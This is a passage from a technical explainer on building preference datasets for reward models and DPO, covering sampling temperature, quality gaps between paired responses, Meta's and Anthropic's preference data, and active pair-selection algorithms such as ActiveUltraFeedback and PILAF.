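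Raising the temperature can bring them back. In this example, restoring the original variety would take a temperature of about 2. For Llama 2, Meta sampled the two responses in each pair from different model variants and varied the temperature to make the responses more diverse.

Meta also measured which temperature gave the highest reward when it kept the best of 10 to 100 samples. For the model trained with RLHF, the best range was 1.2 to 1.3, higher than the 0.7 to 1.0 that Lambert describes as typical for this kind of sampling. The best temperature changed during training, so Meta had to keep adjusting it.

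That measurement was for best-of-N training, and the best temperature for annotation may well be lower. If one of 100 samples is excellent, the other 99 can be poor and waste only computing time. In a comparison, an annotator has to read both responses, and if one is poor, the choice is usually too easy for the reward model to learn much from it.

High temperatures can quickly ruin a response because a language model has so many unlikely tokens to choose from. If one sensible token has a probability of 99% and 1,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 1% equally, a temperature of 1.3 raises the chance of picking an unsuitable token from 1% to about 13%.

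Developers often prevent this with top-p sampling, which keeps only the fewest most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The original HelpSteer used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.80. That top-p would remove all the unsuitable tokens in the example above, but it can also remove reasonable alternatives. In the example with three continuations, the first alone has a probability of 0.80, so the model would choose it every time.

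Low temperatures can strengthen style shortcuts as well as reduce variety. Suppose a single token decides whether a response uses bullet points, and at a temperature of 1 model A chooses them 80% of the time and model B 20%. At a temperature of 0.2, A would choose them 99.9% of the time and B 0.1%. If A wrote every preferred response and B every rejected one, the accuracy of a classifier based only on bullet points would rise from 80% to 99.9%. Curci and colleagues generated their responses at a temperature of 0.2, so the style differences they measured may be larger than they would be at the higher temperatures common in preference data.

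## Close pairs and clearly different pairs

The models and sampling settings that developers choose also affect the quality gap between the two responses in a pair. Two explanations of why the sky is blue may both be accurate and suitable for a child, but one may use a slightly better comparison. A judge's choice between them could teach the reward model a fine distinction, but another judge might easily choose differently. If one of the responses explained the tides instead, nearly every judge would reject it. That label would be reliable, but a reward model that already predicts it would learn almost nothing from it.

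### How much one comparison teaches

A small calculation shows how these two effects balance. Suppose a response's reward is a single feature, such as clarity, multiplied by a weight w. The true weight is 1, but the reward model has to estimate it from comparisons. If two responses differ by d in clarity, a judge prefers the clearer one with probability p = σ(wd).

Let y be 1 if the judge picks the clearer response and 0 otherwise. When w changes slightly, the log-probability of the label changes at the rate d(y − p). At the true weight this rate averages zero over many labels, and its variance is d² times the variance of y, which is p(1 − p). Statisticians call this variance the Fisher information:

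I = d² p(1 − p)

After n such comparisons, the standard error of the estimated weight is about 1/√(nI).

| Feature difference d | Chance that the better response wins | Information per comparison | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 230 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 | 350 |
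| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 | 1,100 |

The factor p(1 − p) is large when the label is hard to predict, and d² is large when the prediction depends heavily on w. Their product peaks near d = 2.4 and stays at or above three-quarters of its maximum for d between about 1.5 and 3.6.

At the best gap, 8% of the labels favour the worse response. These labels are useful because their frequency shows how much judges care about the feature. If w were 0.5, the clearer response would win 77% of the time instead of 92%. At d = 0.5, the same change in w would lower its win rate only from 62% to 56%, a difference that takes many more labels to detect.

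### What the calculation leaves out

Real rewards depend on many features, so two responses can have similar rewards and still differ greatly. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) gives the general formula, which replaces d² with a matrix built from all the feature differences. Suppose accuracy and clarity both have a weight of 1, and one response is 2.4 higher in accuracy but 2.4 lower in clarity. The judge is equally likely to choose either response. If the weight of clarity is known, the comparison provides 2.4² × 0.25 = 1.44 units of information about the weight of accuracy, more than three times the maximum with one feature. If both weights are unknown, such pairs show only how judges trade accuracy against clarity, so developers need other pairs as well.

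Shen and colleagues recommend pairs with varied features and moderate reward differences. They compare a pair with a large reward difference to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability.

The best gap also depends on what the reward model needs to learn. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* considers how much information a label gives about the reward difference between the two responses being compared. That information is greatest when the responses are equally good, which would suit someone who only wanted to know which of the two was better. A reward model needs weights that also apply to other responses, so the peak in the table is at a larger gap.

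*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) also shows that if an inattentive judge's choices depend only half as strongly on the rewards, a label on a near-tie carries a quarter as much information about the reward difference. In the one-feature model, the best gap for such a judge doubles to 4.8. If judges follow the formula but 5% of their labels are then flipped at random by mistake, the best gap instead falls to about 2, and the information at d = 4 falls from 0.28 to 0.07. Developers therefore need to know what kinds of errors their judges make before they can choose a gap.

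The calculation also assumes that the reward model isn't misspecified, so that a weight learned from one kind of pair applies to every other.

### Strength of preference at Meta and Anthropic

Llama 2's annotators rated on a four-point scale how strongly they preferred the response they chose. Touvron and colleagues report the accuracy of the helpfulness and safety reward models at each level, with each model tested on comparisons from its own area.

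| Annotator's rating of the chosen response | Helpfulness reward model | Safety reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

If all helpfulness pairs with the same rating had the same reward gap, that gap would be at least 1.4 for the top rating and at least 0.2 for the bottom one under the Bradley–Terry model. In the one-feature model, a comparison with a gap of 1.4 provides about 30 times as much information as one with a gap of 0.2. This rough estimate suggests that even Meta's clearest helpfulness pairs were not too easy on average.

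Anthropic's data support the assumed link between reward gaps and labels. Bai and colleagues grouped held-out comparisons by the difference between the reward model's two scores. For a model trained only on helpfulness data, the share of correct predictions closely followed the logistic function of that difference. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident.

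Touvron and colleagues expected lower accuracy on similar responses because annotators then rely on subtle details and personal taste. Their annotators also agreed less often on these pairs. They argue that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model, but they present this as a judgement, not an experimental result.

To make more use of the ratings, Meta added a margin m to the reward model's loss:

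−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

Suppose the chosen response already scores 3 points higher than the rejected one. Without a margin, the loss is 0.05 and the update is small. With a margin of 3, the loss is 0.69, the same as the ordinary loss for two equal scores, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Meta tried a small margin, which ranged from 1 for the strongest preference to 0 for the weakest, and a large one, which ranged from 3 to 0.

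| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better, or unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The gains were modest, and on near-ties the large margin did slightly worse than no margin. Margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes, which Touvron and colleagues warn could affect reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO. Meta later dropped the margin because it helped less as the dataset grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

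Near-ties became much more common over the 14 batches of comparisons collected for Llama 2. The paper's appendix shows that the share rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, while the share rated "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to better chat models, which often gave annotators two equally good responses. Because the later batches were also the largest, Meta collected most of its data when clear preferences were becoming less common.

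Meta kept near-ties in Llama 2's training data but filtered out pairs with similar responses for Llama 3. Anthropic also asked how strong each preference was, but Bai and colleagues discarded every comparison with the weakest rating and gave the rest equal weight.

Discarding near-ties removes many noisy labels, but it can also remove evidence that a feature is unimportant. Suppose two responses are equally good and only one uses emojis. If judges don't care about emojis, their choices will split evenly, and enough of these labels will teach the reward model to give emojis no weight. Without such pairs, the model may reward emojis because the better responses in the clear pairs tended to contain them.

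### The case for large gaps

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if both are no better than what it already writes. The researchers first tested this on a formatting habit. Llama 3.2 3B used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Fine-tuning it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. But training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Training it to prefer two headings to three lowered the average to 1.1, and training it on pairs in which both responses had three headings left the average almost unchanged from 5.9.

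The model evidently learned a direction from these pairs, and nothing in them indicated where to stop. That can help when the direction is general quality, but the same experiment shows how far DPO can exaggerate a superficial difference.

The main experiment started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which had been fine-tuned but not yet trained on preferences. The researchers kept the Tulu 3 prompts but had a small model write every preferred response and an even smaller one from the same family write every rejected response, with no judge labelling the pairs.

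| Preference data used for DPO | Average score on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B preferred to Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B preferred to Llama 3.2 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B preferred to Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tulu 3 data, with stronger models and GPT-4o as judge | 63.0 |

The trained model scored well above Qwen 2.5 3B, which generated the responses it learned to prefer and averaged only 57.5. GPT-4o's labels matched the size-based labels on 80.5% of these pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave a similar result of 62.9. Labelling by size rather than with a judge saved about $10,000.

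To study how the size of the quality gap affects training, the researchers built 21 datasets from all pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and GPT-4o rated samples of their responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32-billion or 14-billion one left the trained model worse than it was before training. In those two cases, DPO lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses. The researchers suspect that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than what the model normally writes, because training then discourages good behaviour.

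They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, in which two "teacher" models label the data and a "student" learns to prefer one teacher's labels to the other's. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the angle between it and the correct direction. Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of this angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. The student improves with high probability if

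(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × overlap

The overlap measures how much the difference between the teachers reinforces the student's errors. In high-dimensional spaces, unrelated errors hardly overlap, so even two poor teachers can help a better student. But training has to stop before the student fits the teachers' errors. The left side also shrinks as the student improves. With a gap of 0.2 between the teachers, it is 0.15 for a student with α₀ = 0.5 and 0.02 for one with α₀ = 0.95.

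*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how developers applied the idea to a full-sized release. Further fine-tuning on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made their model worse, which they took to mean it had little left to gain from imitation. Pairing the same responses with much worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B made them useful again. When another team reused this dataset, DPO at first lowered their model's accuracy, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. DPO worked after the team switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly among those parts. The same recipe had caused no such problem in an ordinary dense model, so the pairs were probably not the cause.

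A large gap does not guarantee that a pair is useful for training, however. Curci and colleagues, who found that models can exploit style differences between a fixed pair of models, got poor results even when they paired Qwen3 32B with Qwen3 0.6B. Results for OLMo 2 also differed between the two groups. In the Delta Learning experiments, pairs from two small Qwen models raised the 7-billion-parameter version's average score from 50.0 to 55.0, slightly more than the original OLMo 2 data did. Curci and colleagues found no average benefit for the 1-billion-parameter version, but they used different pairs of models and fewer benchmarks, so the size of the trained model may not explain the difference. Neither group used human labels or a separate reward model.

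### Selecting human comparisons by their gap

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, tested pairs with large score gaps from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They trained a reward model on all the comparisons and used it to score both responses in each pair. They call the absolute difference between these scores the Preference Difference. They then trained a new reward model on only the pairs with the largest differences and used that model to train a policy with PPO.

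GPT-4 compared the policies' responses with the ones that humans had preferred in the test data. Each figure below is the best result among several dataset sizes.

| Base model | All comparisons | Random selection | Largest Preference Difference | Share kept by Preference Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
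| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

Each win rate comes from 512 prompts, which gives a standard error of about two percentage points. Choosing the best of several sizes probably exaggerates the gains, but the selected data also did better than random data at nearly every size. The benefit generally declined when the researchers kept less than half of the data. They suggest that the model learned an oversimplified preference from the remaining comparisons.

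The selected data did not make the reward models noticeably more accurate on held-out human comparisons, but it did make their scores more confident. Lin and colleagues count this as an improvement, though higher confidence without higher accuracy can be a fault. Their results are therefore better evidence about the trained policies, as judged by GPT-4, than about how well the reward models predict human preferences.

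Their theoretical argument is that large gaps reduce the difference between the loss from a single label and the average loss over many judges. But their calculation assumes that the label always goes to the response that judges are more likely to prefer. If labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model is correct, the average squared difference is d²p(1 − p), where d is now the reward gap. This is also the expression for the information in the one-feature model. It is small for both very clear pairs and near-ties, so reducing this noise can't by itself justify preferring large gaps.

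Mislabelled pairs may explain more of the benefit. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge 512 training pairs 12 times each. It agreed with the human label less than half the time for the fifth of pairs with the smallest Preference Difference, and 83% of the time for the fifth with the largest. Removing pairs with small differences therefore removed many labels that were, at least according to GPT-4, close to random.

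### Ranking responses that are already good

Late in training, a policy rarely produces the bad responses that make a pair easy to judge. To improve the policy further, the reward model has to distinguish among good responses, including those that Llama 2's annotators found increasingly hard to tell apart.

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show mathematically why errors among the best responses do the most harm. They rank the starting policy's responses by true quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Training with a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), where r is its score, so it strongly favours the highest scores. At β = 0.02, about 99% of the trained policy's output comes from the best tenth of the starting policy's responses. The KL divergence is only about 2.9, well within the range of ordinary reinforcement learning.

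With a perfect reward model, the trained policy's average quality in this example is 0.98. If the reward model reverses the order of the best tenth of responses, the average falls to 0.92. If it instead reverses the order of the other nine-tenths but still ranks them below the best tenth, the average falls only to 0.97. A reward model can therefore do well on easy comparisons and still guide the policy poorly.

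Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with written scoring criteria instead of a Bradley–Terry reward model. GPT-4.1 compared two responses to a prompt and added criteria that distinguished them. A smaller model then used the criteria to score a policy during reinforcement learning. On one set of general prompts, the policy trained with the initial criteria had a win rate of 31.3% against a stronger model. The win rate was 33.5% with criteria from pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responses, 36.8% with pairs from the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 39.7% with four varied pairs of excellent responses. The pattern was similar for medical and financial prompts.

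This experiment varied the quality of both responses but did not control the gap between them. GPT-4.1 also judged the final responses, so the results do not measure human preferences. The results support including strong responses in the comparisons, but two strong responses can still differ clearly if one makes a serious factual error.

Meta also got high-quality pairs for Llama 3 from edited responses. Annotators sometimes edited the response they had chosen, which produced a ranking with the edited response first, the original second and the rejected response last. The edited and original versions may be very similar, but the label should be more reliable than an ordinary choice between similar responses because someone made the edits to improve the text.

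### Pairs that are hard for the judge or the model

Researchers often call a pair difficult without specifying whether judges can't choose reliably or the model can't learn the distinction behind a reliable label. Collecting more labels helps with the first problem, while the second may require a more capable model.

| | Easy for the model to predict | Hard for the model to predict |
|---|---|---|
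| Judges can identify the better response | One answer is relevant and the other is not | One proof contains a subtle error that an expert notices |
| Judges can't identify the better response | Judges can't check the facts, so they choose the longer answer | Two good answers divide the judges |

The expert's comparison of the two proofs could be the most valuable of these, if the model can learn from it. The longer but unchecked answer is dangerous because the labels look consistent and the model learns them easily. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and found that the workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. On a separate test of honesty and helpfulness, the reward model made three confident mistakes, each time scoring a thorough but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance.

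In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how difficult each pair was for a model. They trained DPO models on half of a dataset and recorded their loss on the other half, then repeated this with different splits. Models of different sizes and families were very consistent in which test pairs they learned early and which they learned late. Training on only the easiest 50% or 60% of pairs gave better results than training on all of them, across four models and two datasets with AI labels.

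The researchers then tested whether the hard pairs were mislabelled. Reversing the labels on the hardest 40% did not prevent the drop in performance, so it is unlikely that most of those labels were wrong. But if judges had chosen almost at random, reversing the labels would have left them just as random, so the test does not rule out that the pairs were hard for the judge.

Changing the model's size gives better evidence that some pairs were hard for the model. When Gao and colleagues added pairs in order of difficulty, a 3-billion-parameter model performed best with 64% of the data and a 14-billion-parameter model with 81%. The larger model could apparently use some comparisons that harmed the smaller one, so a dataset filtered for one model may be too easy for its successor.

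Filtering by loss can also remove pairs whose loss is high only because the judge chose the less likely response. In the one-feature model, these upsets make up 8% of labels at the most informative gap. Removing them would make the better response appear to win every time, and the reward model would overestimate how much the feature matters. Preference Difference does not single out upsets, because it uses the size of the score gap regardless of which response won.

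In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured a pair's difficulty by the gap between an AI judge's ratings of its two responses. The ratings differed by less than one point in about half of UltraFeedback's pairs. They divided the dataset into three levels of difficulty and trained a model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Results were best with the largest gaps and worst with the smallest.

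The small-gap pairs became useful when the researchers trained the model to imitate the preferred responses instead of using DPO on these pairs. They first used DPO on the easier pairs, then fine-tuned the model on only the preferred responses from the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5. This worked better than DPO on the whole dataset. Imitation avoids the problem of DPO lowering the probability of both responses, and a wrong label does little harm when both responses are good. But imitation also ignores the rejected response, so the improvement shows that the preferred responses were worth imitating, not that the model learned the small differences between the two.

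Asking several people to judge the same pair can help separate the two kinds of difficulty. Doing this precisely for every pair is expensive, because Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating the chance of a preference to within 10 percentage points, at 95% confidence, can take as many as 97 labels. But a few labels per pair can still be very informative about a group of pairs. If each judge has a 55% chance of preferring the better response, three judges will all agree about 26% of the time. If the chance is 95%, they will all agree about 86% of the time. When judges usually agree on a group of pairs that the reward model gets wrong, the reward model is more likely to be at fault than the labels.

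## Algorithms that choose which responses to compare

Developers can estimate the quality gap between two responses before anyone judges them. With even a rough reward model, software can score many candidate responses, calculate which pair looks most useful to compare, and send only that pair to the judge. Researchers call this active learning.

Many of the methods come from the dueling bandits problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines, plays two at a time, and learns only which of the two paid more. In preference data, the machines correspond to candidate responses, and a judge picks the better response in each pair.

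### How ActiveUltraFeedback builds a dataset

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared nine ways of choosing pairs within one system. They reused the roughly 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and processed them in batches of 64. For each batch, the software:

1. collects a response to every prompt from each of 30 open models, which range from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters;
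2. predicts the reward of each response and the uncertainty of that prediction;
3. applies a rule that picks two of the 30 responses;
4. sends the pair to an AI judge, which labels the better response;
5. retrains the reward predictor on the comparisons collected so far.

The predictor is an ensemble of 20 small networks. All of them read the same internal representation of a response, which comes from an existing reward model with 4 billion parameters that stay fixed. The networks start from different random values, so their predictions tend to agree where the comparisons leave little doubt and to scatter elsewhere. The average prediction is the estimated reward r, and the standard deviation s measures the uncertainty. Together they give each response a plausible range:

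upper bound: u(a) = r(a) + k s(a)

lower bound: l(a) = r(a) − k s(a)

The constant k is 1 or 2. Applying the Bradley–Terry model to these bounds gives the highest and lowest plausible chance that a judge prefers a to b:

p_high(a, b) = σ(u(a) − l(b))

p_low(a, b) = σ(l(a) − u(b))

### Five rules for picking a pair

Three of the rules come from research on dueling bandits.

- InfoMax picks the pair with the largest p_high(a, b) − p_low(a, b). It looks for uncertainty and ignores quality.
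- Double Thompson sampling (DTS) draws a random reward for every response, uniformly between its bounds, and takes the response with the highest draw. It then redraws until a different response comes top. If that takes too many attempts, it picks the second response at random.
- MaxMinLCB first finds each response's lowest p_low against any opponent, and takes the response for which this worst case is best. It pairs that response with the opponent that produced the worst case.

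Melikidze and colleagues added two rules based on the Delta Learning Hypothesis, which holds that the difference in quality between two responses matters more than how good each one is.

- Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) takes the response with the highest draw, as DTS does, but pairs it with the response that has the lowest value in a fresh draw.
- DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest p_high(a, b), which is the pair that could plausibly have the biggest gap.

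Suppose there are only three candidates. A is reliably good, B comes from an erratic model, and C is probably weak.

| Response | Estimated reward | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.8 | −0.5 | 2.1 |
| C | 0.0 | −1.1 | 1.1 |

These bounds give the following chances that the judge prefers the first response in each pair.

| Pair | Lowest plausible chance | Highest plausible chance | Range |
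|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 35% | 95% | 60 points |
| A and C | 60% | 97% | 37 points |
| B and C | 17% | 96% | 79 points |

InfoMax picks B and C, the pair with the widest range. DTS picks A and B unless it runs out of redraws, because C's highest possible draw is below A's lowest. MaxMinLCB also picks A and B, because A's worst case is a 35% chance of winning, against B, and the worst cases for B and C are far worse.

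DeltaUCB picks A and C, whose highest plausible chance is 97%. DRTS chooses randomly, picking A and C about 72% of the time, A and B 21%, and B and C 7%, so it occasionally tests whether B is better or worse than the ensemble predicts.

### Results for policies and reward models

Melikidze and colleagues used the resulting datasets to fine-tune Tulu 3 8B SFT with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model from the same starting model. They measured the fine-tuned model's average score on four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and chat quality. The starting model averaged 0.506 on these benchmarks and scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2. The table shows the gains over those scores and the AI judge's average ratings of the responses on a scale of 1 to 5.

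| Rule | Preferred response | Rejected response | Gain in mean downstream score | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.5 | 3.6 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback's method | 4.7 | 3.8 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| Best and worst of all 30, as rated by the judge | 4.9 | 1.6 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Qwen3 32B preferred to Qwen3 0.6B | 4.5 | 2.9 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| InfoMax | 3.7 | 3.2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
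| DTS | 4.9 | 4.6 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.9 | 4.7 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | 4.8 | 2.0 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.7 | 2.1 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

With DPO, the rules that produced large gaps did far better than the others. Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB worked better than fine-tuning on 60,000 random pairs. The fixed Qwen pairs had the highest downstream average, mainly because of the chat benchmark. On the other three benchmarks, DRTS gained 0.083 on average and the Qwen pairs gained 0.077.

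DTS and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses, as intended, but paired them with others that were nearly as good. These methods aim for low regret, which means rarely choosing a response that is worse than the best one. Regret matters when the judges are users who want a good answer, but it matters much less when a developer is building a dataset, because a bad response can make the pair more informative.

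Two responses rated 4.9 and 4.6 differ little in anything the judge measures, so the label carries little information about what makes a response good. Training on such pairs with DPO may also make the model worse, as it did in the Delta Learning experiments that paired responses from two strong Qwen models. But DPO can't fully explain the poor results of DTS and MaxMinLCB, because they also produced worse reward models than random selection did.

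Random pairs were much more competitive for reward models. A reward model has to score many kinds of response, and random selection from 30 models can produce 435 combinations of models, with gaps of every size. The fixed Qwen pairs contain only one, which makes style shortcuts easy to learn. Melikidze and colleagues also attribute these results to diversity. InfoMax fits this explanation. It favoured small, erratic models and gave poor results with DPO, but its reward model scored slightly higher than the one trained on random pairs.

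### How robust the advantage is

The advantage of DRTS and DeltaUCB over random pairs for training reward models may be mostly noise. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the two methods with five random seeds, the average gains on RewardBench 2 were 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the 0.278 from a single run with random pairs. The average downstream gains also fell, to 0.114 and 0.101, but were still more than twice the gain from random pairs.

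Tuning may have inflated the figures in the table. For each rule that uses the ensemble, the researchers tried 12 combinations of settings and kept the one with the best benchmark performance, separately for DPO and for reward models. Random selection has no such settings to tune.

The downstream advantage over random pairs held on three other collections of prompts, where it ranged from 0.047 to 0.068. It varied much more with the training method than with the prompts. With IPO, an alternative to DPO that uses a different loss, the gain was 0.123 for random pairs, 0.128 for DTS, 0.126 for DeltaUCB and 0.158 for DRTS. With SimPO, another alternative to DPO, it was 0.166 for random pairs, 0.175 for DeltaUCB and 0.181 for DRTS. DTS data was weak for DPO but about as good as random pairs for IPO. Training on InfoMax data with IPO reduced the model's score on the mathematics benchmark from 0.758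 to almost zero.

An AI judge, Qwen3 235B, provided all the labels except the fixed Qwen ones. It rated each response on the same four qualities as UltraFeedback's original judge, and the response with the higher average was labeled as preferred. In a separate test, its choices matched human ones 62.7% of the time. Large gaps might help less with human judges if they disagreed with the ensemble about which responses were bad.

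Generating 30 responses to every prompt took about 600 GPU hours, or 36 seconds of one GPU's time per prompt, and 28 of the 30 responses never reached the dataset. This is a large expense when the judge is a cheap AI model, but for each prompt it would probably be small compared with paying a person to read and compare two responses. Fewer models can be enough. In a separate set of runs, DRTS gained 0.112 with all 30 models and 0.090 with only the five largest and five smallest. With the 15 largest it gained only 0.017, presumably because there were no longer bad responses to pair with good ones.

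A developer in a specialised field might not get such good predictions, because the ensemble was built on a reward model that other developers had already trained on preference data. An equally good reward model may not exist for, say, legal advice in a less common language.

### Choosing among the current policy's responses

ActiveUltraFeedback drew its responses from a fixed pool of models. When the current policy generates every candidate, the quality gaps tend to be smaller, so a selection rule has less variation in quality to use.

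The simulation by Asghari and colleagues shows that selection can still help. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 responses, and an ensemble of 100 networks predicted the chance that each response would beat each of the others. The software sent the judge the pair for which the networks' predictions varied most. For one prompt, which asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the predictions varied least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most for "positive" and "Neutral."

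Choosing the most uncertain pair of the 16 responses gave clearly higher win rates than picking two at random in an otherwise similar version. This comparison nearly isolates the effect of selection.

InfoMax measures uncertainty differently from Asghari and colleagues' rule, so its poor performance doesn't necessarily conflict with that result. Suppose one network gives responses A and B rewards of 3 and 2, and another gives them 1 and 0. Both networks predict the same probability that A will win, so Asghari and colleagues' measure of uncertainty is zero. InfoMax computes a separate range for each reward. With k = 1, the ranges are 1 to 3 for A and 0 to 2 for B, so A's chance of winning could be anywhere from 27% to 95%. Melikidze and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping all the networks' scores close to zero, but their rule can still treat uncertainty about how good both responses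 are as uncertainty about which is better.

Asghari and colleagues used the comparisons to train a reward model, which then guided the policy, whereas Melikidze and colleagues trained the policy directly on the chosen pairs to test downstream performance. InfoMax's results on RewardBench 2 suggest that uncertain pairs can improve a reward model without being good examples for DPO.

DTS also did well in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), where Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues found that it needed far fewer comparisons than sampling pairs directly from the language model and was the best of the methods they tried. They updated the reward model but not the language model. Comparing strong candidates makes more sense if the reward model is used to find the best response in a large batch.

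In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported a negative result from comparing a two-step selection method with random pairs. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters using DPO on responses from the current policy. The two-step method keeps the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable, then labels the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, β log[π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)]. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues had reported in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) that prompts with larger differences of this kind were more useful for training, in tests on film reviews and Reddit summaries.

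Oh and colleagues found that selection did not consistently improve win rate, although it made each cycle of labelling and training take about 20 times as long. The result was similar with several reward models as judges and with models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. They suggest that the policy's own responses are already so informative that a random pair is hard to improve on. The implicit reward may also be unreliable early in training, because the policy and the reference model are identical before the first update, which makes the implicit reward zero for every response.

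Selection sometimes prevented a collapse in accuracy. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma 2B to be harmless using random pairs, its average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. The drop varied widely between runs, which suggests that a few runs failed badly. With selected pairs, accuracy changed by less than half a point. The differences were much smaller for two stronger base models, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, so the benefit may be limited to models that training easily damages. Oh and colleagues tested only this method, so their result does not rule out the approach of Asghari and colleagues.

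### Sampling more informative pairs with PILAF

PILAF changes how the policy generates the two responses, so there is no need to produce a large batch and discard most of it. Feng and colleagues treat the implicit reward r(a) as the policy's current estimate of how good a response is, and use it to define two variants of the policy:

π⁺(a | x) ∝ π(a | x) exp(r(a))

π⁻(a | x) ∝ π(a | x) exp(−r(a))

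For half of the pairs, both responses come from the ordinary policy. For the other half, one comes from π⁺ and one from π⁻. If β is 0.1 and a response is 20 times as likely under the current policy as under the reference model, its implicit reward is 0.3, so π⁺ multiplies its weight by 1.35 and π⁻ multiplies it by 0.74. π⁺ therefore goes further in the direction that training has already taken, and π⁻ goes part of the way back toward the reference model.

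The software applies this one token at a time by combining the policy's logits, h, with the reference model's, h_ref. It uses (1 + β)h − βh_ref for π⁺ and (1 − β)h + βh_ref for π⁻. If the policy gives one of two tokens a logit 2 higher than the other and the reference model gives both the same logit, the policy picks the first token 88% of the time, π⁺ 90% and π⁻ 86%. These small differences add up over a long response.

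Feng and colleagues designed PILAF to correct a mismatch between the DPO loss and the developer's real goal, which is to maximise the true reward. Suppose the policy underestimates the reward gap between two responses by 1. If it predicts a gap of 0 and the true gap is 1, judges prefer the better response 73% of the time instead of the predicted 50%. If it predicts 2 and the true gap is 3, they do so 95% of the time instead of 88%. The second error has less than a third of the effect on the loss, although both matter equally for the developer's goal. The exact version of PILAF compensates by drawing pairs with large predicted gaps more often. If two pairs are equally common under ordinary sampling, one with a predicted gap of 2 appears 2.4 times as often under PILAF as one with a predicted gap of 0.

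The gradient-alignment theorem expresses this as

∇L = −(β/Z) ∇J + T₂

L is the expected DPO loss, J is the average true reward minus the KL penalty, Z is a positive constant, and T₂ is an error term. If T₂ is small, the update that reduces L fastest also increases J fastest. With ordinary sampling, these two updates can differ.

The theorem assumes that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the rewards and their gradients are bounded. It also gives prompts different weights in the loss. The bound on T₂ grows with the average squared error in the policy's predicted gaps, so the guarantee is strongest when the policy already predicts preferences well. The bound also contains the factor 1 + e^(2R), where R is the largest possible absolute reward. This factor is about 8 for R = 1 and about 400 for R = 3.

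If the policy's implicit reward can represent the true reward exactly, PILAF also makes the estimates from noisy labels most precise in the directions that affect J most.

The practical algorithm leaves out the prompt weights and always splits the pairs equally between the two kinds of sampling. The exact scheme would use π⁺ and π⁻ for at least half of the pairs, and for more on prompts where the implicit rewards vary widely.

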